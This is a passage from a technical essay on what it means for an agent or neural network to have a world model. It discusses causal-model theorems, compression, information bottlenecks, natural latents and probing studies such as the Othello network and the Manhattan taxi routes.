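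The permitted changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a constant amount, and choosing between such changes at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't train further after it. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions are enough to recover the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is small but not zero, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to the regret, though weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

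The method again finds the point at which a decision changes. Suppose a monitor has to say whether the robot in room 0 is charging, and someone muffles the bell that rings there. To find the probability c of charging with the bell muffled, we tell the monitor that, with probability q, someone has instead carried the robot to room 5, where it can't charge. The total chance of charging is now (1 − q)c, and the monitor should answer "yes" only if this is above one half. If its answer changes at q = 0.375, then c = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A monitor that believed the bell caused charging would expect no charging with the bell muffled, so it would answer "no" for every q.

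Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. To judge which patients are most at risk without first experimenting on them, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms, not just which symptoms usually occur together.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. The second assumption fits the monitor, but not the robot, whose moves change its position. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to agents that act on their environment, and say that the second assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also fails in some environments. If a variable changes how widely the utility varies but not its average, no decision will reveal it.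 Such cases require a precise coincidence of probabilities, so the theorem holds for "almost all" environments in the mathematical sense.

### New goals and new environments

An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. A robot that can only move can achieve every goal even if it wrongly believes that the bell in room 0 causes charging. But the mistake matters if someone might muffle the bell.

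Richens and colleagues make the same point with an example in which two variables, X and Y, change together at each step and X causes Y. An agent with the correct transition function can plan perfectly for every goal. But almost any such function is equally compatible with Y causing X, so success at every goal doesn't show that the agent knows which variable causes the other.

Conversely, an agent that adapts to every permitted change while pursuing one objective has all the information it needs for other objectives that depend on the same variables. Richens and Everitt call this surprising because they never vary the agent's objective. But the comparison combines theorems about different kinds of task, since theirs covers single decisions and the later one covers long sequences of actions.

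The difference between new goals and new environments also depends on what the agent can do. Once the robot has an arm that can muffle the bell, new goals can test knowledge that previously only a new environment could test.

Neither kind of success reveals everything about causes. Suppose the robot slips while going clockwise from room 3. It would also have slipped going anticlockwise if the whole floor was wet at that moment, but it might not have if each doorway is slippery at different times. Both explanations can give exactly the same probability for each move. Nayebi proves that even a perfectly recovered transition function does not, in general, determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

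### What a recovered model proves

A method for recovering an agent's model must not supply the model itself. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps could find almost any algorithm in a random network because the maps did the computation themselves. The procedure from Richens and colleagues only records the agent's first moves, finds where they change and divides two numbers, in the same way for every agent and environment. The probabilities must therefore come from the agent. However, the researcher supplies the list of states and defines all the goals in terms of it, so the procedure can't discover that an agent divides up its environment differently.

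This method needs many questions, which limits its use. The experiment's environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 250 attempts per goal, binary search takes about eight questions for each combination, or 16,000 in all. If we include the lamps in the twelve-room ring, there are about 7.2 billion combinations. Nobody could list all the states for a robot with a camera. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work. They hope people could use such methods to recover models from capable AI systems and check whether those systems' plans are safe.

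One could also object that the proof assumes what it sets out to show. To choose correctly between "at most k successes" and "more than k successes", an agent must know roughly how likely a success is, so the goals are in effect questions about the transition function. Cifuentes similarly observes that the agent that moves at random has to understand only the arithmetic that shows which alternative is likelier. Richens and colleagues reply that these are simple either-or navigation tasks, and that other sets of tasks would probably also be sufficient. They suggest that an animal might face such choices when a failed attempt could kill it. The reply is reasonable for an agent that can achieve every goal up to a certain depth, since these goals are among them. It doesn't help if we know only that an agent does well at ordinary tasks, as the example of the robot that always goes clockwise shows.

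Real agents are also competent at only some tasks. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that do well only at certain tasks with certain actions. Such an agent's policy encodes a partial model that covers those actions. This conclusion is more realistic, but to apply it we need to know which tasks an agent is reliably good at.

An agent can meet every assumption without predicting anything. Suppose an engineer works out the correct first move for every question about ten attempts in the ring, and stores the answers in the robot. There are 432 combinations of room, move and next room, and ten useful values of k for each, so this takes 4,320 entries. Another 144 entries tell the robot how to get from any room to any other. The robot makes the best choice for each of these goals, and we can recover the transition function from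 its answers. But it only looks up what to do, and cannot combine two entries to work out where a new sequence of moves would lead.

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claims about what the agent knows. They also argue that a capable network's internal activity must encode the model, because the activity determines the policy. But each question produces its own activity, and each answer contains only one comparison, so the proof doesn't require the whole model to be in the network's activity at any one moment. The information may be spread over the network's weights and show up only across thousands of answers.

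The procedure can also miss a model that an agent has. An agent with an accurate model may plan badly and fail at the goals, and its choices then reveal little about the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that looking inside such an agent might still reveal its model. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what follows from success.

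## When do the three requirements support each other, and when do they conflict?

A robot that only looks up stored answers can reveal its environment's whole transition function, so neither success nor information is enough to show that an agent has a model. Trivial devices can also meet each of the three requirements on its own. A putter fixed at one angle is efficient, because nothing is more compact. The robot's log of its moves meets the causal requirement, because it matches the robot's position whatever moves someone forces it to make. The twelve-entry charger policy is relevant to the task, because it contains every distinction the robot needs for recharging. We have to combine the requirements to exclude all three devices.

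### How each requirement limits the others

A limit on how much computation the interpretation map can use excludes the log, because the rest of the robot can't add up the moves to find out which room it is in.

Interventions rule out compact summaries that only correlate with what matters, such as the bell that rings when the robot is in room 0. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) gives an example from genetics, in which researchers want a short summary of four positions in a mouse gene, where mutations may occur, that predicts the mouse's body mass. Laboratory strains are heavier than strains descended from wild mice, and the two groups also tend to carry different mutations. A mutation that is common in wild-derived mice therefore predicts low mass even if it has no effect on mass. A summary chosen only for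 compactness and prediction would keep such a mutation, although removing it would not make the mice heavier.

Causal accuracy and compactness don't settle how much detail a model should have. If the robot's commands keep their names, there are exactly six error-free ways to merge the rooms of the ring. Each keeps only the remainder when the room number is divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Dividing by 1 gives the most compact model, a single state that never changes. Only the robot's tasks give a reason to prefer another. If every even-numbered room had a charger, the two-state model would be enough for recharging. With chargers in rooms 0, 4 and 8, the robot would need the four-state model, and with one charger it needs all twelve rooms.

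### Are causal descriptions shorter?

It would be easier to meet the requirements together if causal descriptions of the world also tended to be the shortest. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose principles that imply roughly this. They start from single objects, written as strings. The information that two strings share is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

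where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. This is the number of bits we save by compressing the two strings together. If two long texts share a lot of information, one author probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third. If two people write down the same 1,000 binary digits, we might suspect that they had agreed on them, unless the digits are those of π. A short program produces π, so the two strings share very little information and may match by coincidence.

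The algorithmic Markov condition extends this idea to any number of objects whose causal links form no loops. Once we have the shortest description of an object's direct causes, only its own effects can give us further information about it. Equivalently, up to a constant,

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | shortest description of xⱼ's direct causes).

Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition by assuming that a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an additional input, and that these additional inputs are independent of one another.

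With only two objects, the condition can't distinguish cause from effect. As Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, explain, describing x first and then y takes as many bits as describing y first and then x. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add a postulate about mechanisms. If X causes Y, the distribution of X and the mechanism that produces Y from X should share no information, so that

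K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)).

Marx and Vreeken's example is the altitude and temperature of cities. The effect of altitude on temperature doesn't depend on how many cities are in the mountains. But estimating a city's altitude from its temperature requires taking into account how common high cities are.

Suppose the lamps in the ring no longer flicker by themselves, and each has a switch. Some switches are on 60 percent of the time and others 80 percent. When a switch is on, the lamp lights 90 percent of the time if the wiring is good and 50 percent if it is bad. When the switch is off, the lamp is dark. Not counting the bits needed to list these percentages, each room takes one bit to record how often its switch is on and another to record whether its wiring is good, which makes 24 bits for the 12 rooms.

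To describe the same facts starting from the lamps, we first need to know how often each lamp is lit. This is 54, 30, 72 or 40 percent of the time, depending on both switch and wiring, so it takes two bits per room. We then need the chance that the switch is on when the lamp is dark, which also has four possible values and takes another two bits per room. Of the 48 bits in total, the second 24 only repeat the first 24 in another form. The two parts are therefore not independent, and under the postulate we reject the hypothesis that the lamps cause the switches. Janzing and Schölkopf use a general version of this example and prove that, up to a constant, neither direction's description can be more than twice as long as the other's.

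### Where the postulate fails

The postulate assumes that mechanisms are independent of one another, which isn't always true. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) describe a counterexample in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*. X varies around zero with a certain spread, and Y is X plus noise with the same spread. A joint description needs to state the spread only once, so the cause and the mechanism share information, and the postulate wrongly rules out X as the cause of Y.

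In other cases it can't determine the causal direction. If the cause and the noise both follow bell curves and the effect depends linearly on the cause, the two directions can look equally independent. And if a hidden third variable causes both X and Y, neither direction is right. Janzing and Schölkopf treat this as an advantage, because a description that includes the third variable may be shorter than the description in either direction, which suggests that a variable is missing.

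Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Even if we find a rule that turns x into y, we can't be sure that they share information, because we may have missed a short program for x. Someone who didn't recognize the digits of π, for example, might miss the short program that generates them. Researchers therefore use minimum description length instead. Marx and Vreeken prove that an idealized version of this measure gives, on average, the same answer as the postulate.

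Causal descriptions save more memory when an agent has to deal with many environments. Suppose ten buildings have the same wiring, but their tenants use the switches differently. A causal description includes the wiring once and the tenants' habits ten times, which takes 12 + 10 × 12 = 132 bits. In the reverse description, both parts change from building to building, so it takes 10 × 48 = 480 bits. Liang and colleagues prove results of this kind for particular ways of encoding models as programs. They do not claim that compression finds the true causes, and which direction compresses better can depend on the encoding. But according to Richens and Everitt's theorem, agents that must adapt to changes in their environment need causal models anyway. These are also the agents for which causal models save the most memory.

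### Compressing away a cause

Compression works against causal knowledge when two causes have the same effect. Suppose a robot's charger can fail for two reasons. On one day in ten there is a power cut, which the robot can't fix. On one day in a thousand a safety switch trips, which the robot could reset. The most compact summary that perfectly predicts whether the charger will work has two values, "working" and "not working". When the charger isn't working, the cause is a power cut in 99 cases out of 100, and a robot with only this summary can't tell when it should reset the switch.

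The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, sets an exchange rate between memory and prediction. It looks for the summary T of the variables X that minimizes

I(X; T) − β I(Y; T).

The first term is the information that the summary T keeps about X, and the second is the information T gives about a target Y. β is the most bits of memory we are willing to use to gain one bit of information about Y. If β is below 1, the best summary is empty, because T can't contain more information about Y than about X.

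In the example, X is the state of the power supply and the switch, and Y is whether the charger works. Distinguishing a tripped switch from a power cut would take only 0.007 extra bits, but it would not improve the prediction of Y, so the bottleneck merges the two however high we set β. We could redefine Y as what happens after each of the robot's possible actions, but then we would have to know in advance which actions matter.

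Simoes and colleagues replace the second term with a measure of how much control T gives over Y. Their causal information bottleneck minimizes

I(X; T) − β I_c(Y | do(T)),

where I_c measures how far interventions on T reduce the uncertainty about Y. In the mouse example, this would drop mutations that only indicate the strain. The formula contains a version of all three requirements, since I(X; T) measures memory, "do" refers to interventions, and Y represents the task. But it doesn't count running time, and T summarizes a set of variables without predicting its own next value.

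The causal version doesn't automatically solve the charger problem. If restoring the power is one of the interventions, "everything is working" is still the best summary. That changes if we include only the switch, which the robot can reach. The switch gives only 0.003 bits of information about whether the charger works when it is left to trip by itself, but 0.76 bits when a coin toss sets it. Simoes and colleagues usually give all interventions equal weight, so a rare setting can matter as much as a common one. An agent that did this for every variable would also use memory on settings that almost never occur and that it can't change.

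The method also requires the effects of interventions, or data from which to calculate them. In the mouse example, someone must have recorded each mouse's strain. When a summary merges different causes, the meaning of an intervention on it may also become unclear. For example, tripping the switch and cutting the power both make the charger "not working", but only the first is easy to reverse. Simoes and colleagues average over the different ways to carry out such an intervention. Xia and Bareinboim write in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that most definitions of causal abstraction fail when detailed interventions with different effects correspond to the same coarse one, as with the diets that raised total cholesterol.

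### Looking further ahead

A summary that is ideal for a task now may be useless for predicting what the same task will require later. Suppose the robot must sound an alarm whenever it is in room 11, 0 or 1. Two classes of rooms, "near" and "far", are enough for this. But the robot can't use them to predict whether it will have to sound the alarm after its next move, because going clockwise leads out of the near class from room 1 but not from room 0. These are the numbers of classes it needs in order to predict the alarm for any sequence of moves:

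| Steps ahead | Classes of rooms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 or more | 12 |

To predict one step ahead, the robot has to distinguish rooms 10, 11, 0, 1 and 2 from one another, but it can merge the other seven. For each further step it predicts, it has to distinguish two more rooms, until there are none left to merge. The smallest summary that lets the robot predict any number of steps ahead therefore has six times as many states as the alarm requires.

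Learned summaries can have the same problem. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent's learned states may lack the Markov property. States with this property, together with the current action, predict the next state as well as the whole past would. They prove that certain conditions guarantee the property and describe a training method that approximately meets them. The method doesn't use rewards, so the agent can learn such states before it has a task, but it may keep distinctions that no later task requires.

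### Exact but too late

An accurate causal model can also be useless because it is slow. Suppose a trolley with a loose wheel rolls towards the robot, which has one second to dodge left or right. A simulation of the wheel, its bearings and the floor always predicts correctly which way the trolley will swerve, but takes three seconds, so a robot that relies on it has to guess and escapes half the time. The rule "it swerves towards the loose wheel" takes a hundredth of a second and is right 90 percent of the time, so a robot that uses it escapes more often. If the robot had four seconds, the simulation would be better because it would finish in time.

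A model may also be fast in one direction and slow in the other. Janzing and Schölkopf mention a case where an effect is easy to calculate from its cause, but calculating the cause from the effect is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem. The causal description might still be the shortest. But an agent that has to work backwards, like a mechanic who hears a noise and looks for the fault, may do better with a list of noises and their usual faults, even though the list is longer and contains no mechanism.

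### Are some abstractions good for nearly every task?

These conflicts would matter less if the same few summaries served almost every task. One reason to expect this, suggested by *Why is abstraction useful?*, is that good summaries keep the information relevant to things far away. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the route within Los Angeles knowing only the highway between the cities and the rough time of arrival, not the route through the Bay Area. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind arrive at approximately the same ones.

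Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which agents must share a summary. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. To explain how the parts are connected, each uses hidden variables, or latents, and theirs may differ. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
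- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both. Anyone who measures the molecules in one region can work out the temperature of the whole gas. Once we know the temperature, the molecules in one region give us almost no further information about those in a distant region.

The main theorem is that any latent that meets the first condition determines any latent that meets the second. This is because all the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through a mediating latent, and a redundant latent consists of information they share. So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use, it must meet the redundancy condition. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so each must determine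 Alice's latent.

So a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are connected, and any two natural latents for the same parts contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell expect that agents with limited memory will tend to use such summaries when they predict one part of the world from another.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that the coin's bias also determines which was more common, leaving at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

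### Objections to natural latents

Many pairs of variables X₁ and X₂ have no natural latent. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time and agree nine times out of ten. An empty latent is perfectly redundant but leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. If we use the first lamp as the latent, it mediates perfectly, but the second lamp leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value.

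A natural latent may also leave out what an agent needs. Suppose the robot moves at random, always by two rooms or not at all. After many steps it could be in any of six rooms, but its room number always stays even or always stays odd. "Even or odd" is therefore a natural latent between the robot's present room and its room much later. It determines whether the robot can ever reach the charger in room 0, but not which way it should go.

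The conditions don't involve interventions either. In the ring with the bell, let X₁ be whether the bell is ringing and X₂ whether the robot is charging. "The robot is in room 0" is a natural latent, but so is "the bell is ringing", because the two are always true together. Alice and Bob could translate each other's latents perfectly and still disagree about whether muffling the bell would stop the charging.

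The theorem also requires the agents to make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how badly it can fail when their predictions differ slightly. Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million random bits from its input to its output, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2^50, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either's mind. But Alice's natural latent can contain a million bits while Bob's can be empty. One way of constructing latents reduces the problem, but its general bound weakens as the number of variables grows. Some commenters doubt that this sensitivity to small differences is a fault, since one short scientific paper can rightly change the concepts researchers use.

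In online discussion of the theory, Adragna raises the opposite worry, that there are too many natural latents. A collection of dogs shares the general properties of dogs, but the grey, three-legged dogs among them share further properties, and so does every other subset. An agent can't learn a latent for every subset. It could use its tasks to choose which ones to learn, but then natural latents can't replace the requirement of task relevance.

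### Tracking states and explaining them

All these summaries describe the state of the world and what follows from it. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses examples from the philosophy of science to argue that a system could track and predict states without understanding them as people do. Suppose a robot starts in room 3 and always jumps four rooms clockwise. A model of the twelve rooms correctly predicts that it will cycle through rooms 7, 11 and 3 forever, but doesn't explain why it never reaches room 0. Because 12 is a multiple of 4, a jump of four rooms never changes the remainder when the room number is divided by 4. That remainder is 3 for every room the robot visits and 0 for room 0.

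One could reply that the model should include the remainder, much as a reviewer of *Beyond World Models* asked why a world model couldn't contain the concept of a prime number. Gupta and Pruthi answered that if people may choose any level of abstraction afterwards, they can describe anything as a world model, and the idea becomes impossible to refute. They therefore fix the level in advance for each of their cases.

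The danger is real, but the three requirements can avoid it without fixing the level. The remainder is an exact causal abstraction of the jumps, it needs only four states, and a robot could use it to decide whether to keep jumping. It meets all three requirements without a special exception, while an arbitrary grouping of the rooms would not. A robot with this model might still not know that the same reasoning applies to rings of other sizes. Gupta and Pruthi's argument is a good reason not to treat a world model as proof of understanding, but it doesn't show that such a robot lacks a model of its own ring.

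### Six systems compared

The table below scores six systems as predictive models. The stored table lists the result of every ten-step plan in the ring. The value-equivalent planner has each room's distance from the charger but predicts that a step from room 3 leads to room 8. The unused simulator is the 36-entry table of moves in a robot whose motors respond only to the numbers on the walls. The person uses a street map to choose a route and can work out what would happen if a road closed.

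| System | Causal abstraction | Algorithmic efficiency | Task relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no: registers cold, but not what heating would do | yes | yes |
| Rock on the beach | no: fails if someone closes the barrier | no: whoever reads it does the work | no |
| Stored table of plans | yes | no: 708,588 entries | yes |
| Value-equivalent planner | partly: right values, wrong room | yes | yes, for one goal |
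| Unused simulator | yes | yes | no: nothing uses it |
| Person with a map | yes | yes | yes |

The rock meets none of the requirements and the person meets all three, so how we weight them doesn't matter in either case. The other four cases are open to dispute. If we added up the scores, the thermostat, the stored table and the unused simulator would each get two out of three, although they have little in common. If we required all three, none of the four would qualify.

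The thermostat, like some living things, qualifies only if we give little weight to predicting the results of actions. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. Molecules on its surface track whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling. The bacterium keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, and if it is falling, the bacterium stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists say that the bacterium keeps an internal model of its surroundings, and it does track a trend that no single measurement would reveal. But this mechanism doesn't predict what the bacterium would find in a direction it hasn't tried.

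The stored table is the longest of the ring's models but also the fastest, so how we judge it depends on whether length or speed matters more. Our judgment of the planner depends on how likely its goal is to change.

Whether people count the unused simulator as a model depends on what they want to know. An engineer looking for information inside the robot would count it, and so would Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, whose definition doesn't require the system to use what it represents. Someone trying to explain the robot's behaviour would not, because the robot would behave the same way without it. If the simulator were connected to the motors, they would all count it as a model, even though its 36 entries would be unchanged.

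## How can the requirements be tested in a trained network?

An engineer can follow a robot's wiring to find out whether its simulator controls its motors. A trained neural network has no labelled parts, so researchers have to infer from experiments whether something in it works as a model.

### A diagram with five parts

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg state what such experiments should look for. W is the world, and M is the proposed world model, a simplified picture of W. An observation function α, such as a camera, maps W to X, the data the network receives. The network's early layers, f₁, turn X into Z, the activity of an inner layer, and its later layers, f₂, turn Z into the output, Y.

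```
X ---- f₁ ---->  Z  ---- f₂ ---->  Y
^                |
α                g
|                v
W ---- φ ----->  M
```

Z contains the world model M if both routes from W to M give the same result for every state w of the world:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Suppose a network reads a log of the robot's moves in the twelve-room ring, starting from room 0, and outputs the first move of a shortest route to the charger. X is the log, and M is the robot's room, written as a point on a circle. The map φ leaves out the lamps, and g has to recover the room from the network's activity.

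Researchers must fix in advance which functions count as simple enough for φ and g. They usually allow only linear functions for g. Restricting φ is harder because nobody can write down the real world as a mathematical object. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore also accept functions for φ that a person can understand and apply.

Their main example is a 2017 network that OpenAI researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron's activity tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Here W includes the reviewers and their feelings, X is the text so far, Y is the next character, and M is the writer's sentiment. A person who labels reviews computes φ, and g reads that neuron's activity.

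### Learned, emergent, causal and local

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions because the diagram alone admits trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no function as simple as g gives M directly from the input X. If the robot's log records clockwise moves as 1 and anticlockwise moves as −1, a linear map gives the net number of steps by adding the entries, so finding that number in the network's activity would not show that the network had learned it. But no linear map gives the robot's room, because twelve clockwise steps return it to its starting room.

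Input data can already contain a good model. Suppose a system has n variables that change smoothly, and we record only one number at each moment, such as the height of the sea in one harbour. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings determine the state of the whole system. If a network that predicts the next reading represents this state, it may only have passed on what was in its input. Similarly, counts of how often words appear near each other contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore think more work is needed to show that language models have learned the maps that researchers find in them.

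Requiring g to be linear also fails to exclude a lookup table with a separate unit for every possible log, because a linear map can assign each unit its room. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a control that replaces f₁ with a random function into a space of the same size. If an equally simple map still recovers M, the original success is no evidence of a model. The table's space has one dimension for every log, so such a map exists and the table's success doesn't count as evidence.

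A model is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output gives M. If the network's task were to name the room, we would expect to find the room in its last layers. If the network outputs only one of three moves, its output doesn't explain finding the room there.

A model is *causal* if it determines what the network does. It is complete if M alone determines the output, as the robot's room determines its best move. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this is possible for small networks with artificial tasks, but unlikely for a system such as ChatGPT. A partial model determines only some aspect of the output. The network wrote negative reviews when the OpenAI researchers held the sentiment neuron at zero, and positive reviews when they held it at one. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, and a later study questioned how much it matters for prediction.

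Finally, a *local* model works only in some situations. For example, one language model tracked the state of a small artificial world while reading descriptions of actions in it, but nobody has shown that it did the same for other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

All these conditions concern state models, not the effects of actions, so a network could meet them all without containing anything like the robot's 36-entry table of moves.

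### Maps made of word associations

To find g, researchers usually train a simple function, called a probe, on examples of the network's activity paired with the correct answers, and then test it on new examples. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark did this with Llama-2, a family of language models. Linear probes could use the models' activity after they read a name to estimate where a place is or when a historical figure died.

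Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test without a language model. Each word had one fixed list of numbers that summarized which words it tends to appear with, and a name was the average of its words' lists. These are the shares of the variation (R²) that the probes explained:

| What the probe reads | Latitude and longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
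| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | about 0.87 | 0.78 |

Word averages can't distinguish two places with the same name. When Barenholtz used vectors that each represented one known place or person, the scores rose to 0.79 for location and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama-2 scored about 0.9 and 0.82. Its typical location error was still much smaller, at 758 kilometres compared with 2,448 for the vectors.

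A high score doesn't require a detailed map, since a predictor given only a place's country scores at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's estimates and the true coordinates was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz trained the probes without any places from one continent, every method did worse on that continent than always guessing its average location.

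*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for such maps. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and the same is true of words for times. A system that captures these frequencies will therefore arrange places roughly as a map does.

The comparison shows that storing associations is enough to produce much of the map. It doesn't quite test whether the map is learned in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because their condition concerns the network's input. Here the input is only a name, which contains no latitude, and the network had to acquire the associations from its training text. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. A map that comes from word counts could still serve an agent well if it were accurate enough for the agent's tasks, but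 a probe alone can't show whether the network uses it.

The same control also applies to some evidence about newer models. Researchers found that the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, predicts what a character in a story is feeling, even if the story never names the emotion. With similar stories and twelve possible emotions, averaged word vectors identified the right one 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random guesses. The control does not apply to the experiments in which researchers changed Claude's activity and altered its behaviour.

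### The Othello network

In the best-known experiment of this kind, the decisive step was also to change a network's activity. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on the board game Othello, in which each move must trap and flip a line of the opponent's discs. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "C5, D6", with no information about the board or the rules.

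After training, the network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it hadn't memorized the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. The second network's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of squares, not much better than with an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 percent in the best layer, compared with at least 25 percent for an untrained network, so the probes' own flexibility can't explain the result. They chose three categories because a linear map can already compute from the list of moves whether a square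 is occupied, but its colour also depends on all the later captures.

For the intervention, they adjusted the network's activity until the probe decoded a different colour for one disc. They had to repeat this in several layers, because otherwise the next layer could restore the original colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions made before the intervention contained an average of 2.68 errors by this measure, and those made after it contained 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no moves from such boards, so the network could hardly have memorized the answers.

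Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially non-linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear form by describing the board differently. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. To recover the colour from this, a probe has to reverse its answer after every move, which a linear map can't do. A network can therefore pass the test with one version of M and fail it with another, even if both versions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is.

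In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They trained the models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the research on the original network as showing that it first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to find legal moves.

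But the record doesn't explain everything the network does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite studies showing that it also relies on various heuristics that can fail in unusual positions. They accept an approximate match as evidence of a model, but one that explains only part of a system's behaviour. The Othello network seems to combine such a model with heuristics.

### Two routes to the same corner

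A network can predict legal moves well without tracking the state. Suppose a wall separates rooms 11 and 0 of the ring, and running into it is illegal. Of the 36 combinations of room and move, 34 are legal, so a network that picks moves at random would pick a legal one 94 percent of the time.

Rooms 3 and 4 allow the same next moves, but longer sequences distinguish them. Four anticlockwise moves in a row are legal only from room 4, and eight clockwise moves only from room 3. More generally, the Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that any two states in the smallest machine that produces exactly the legal sequences differ in at least one possible continuation.

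*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the theorem into two tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same state, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. A pair fails if the network accepts any continuation after only one route. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different states, and the network should find the continuations that are valid after only one of them.

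Their main case is a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained three networks on taxi routes, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first network was trained only on shortest routes, the second on the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and the third on random walks. The next turns that all three predicted were legal almost 100 percent of the time.

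| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Share of true differences found | Valid trips with 10 percent random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, 96 to 99 percent of each network's trips were valid. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one turn in ten with another legal turn, the first two networks got lost almost immediately (last column). Their training data contained little except efficient routes, so training had never required them to learn what lay off those routes. Even the third network completed only 74 percent of its trips when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns.

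Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the third network's directions. It had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

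*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes this conclusion based on an examination of the taxi network's internals. It reports that the network represents the intersections and the streets between them accurately, and that targeted changes to the network's activity show that it uses this map to navigate. The mistakes could then come from the parts that locate the taxi on the map and guide it. Similarly, if the robot's register sometimes skipped a number, its moves would suggest a ring with missing doors even with a perfect 36-entry table. We therefore can't tell a bad map from bad use of a good one by drawing a map from a network's directions. Errors in locating the taxi are also unlikely to be as random as the ones Vafa and colleagues added, so their comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

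Both studies can be right about what they measured. The network behaves incoherently, and the detours show that this harms its performance, but an error in the map need not be the cause.

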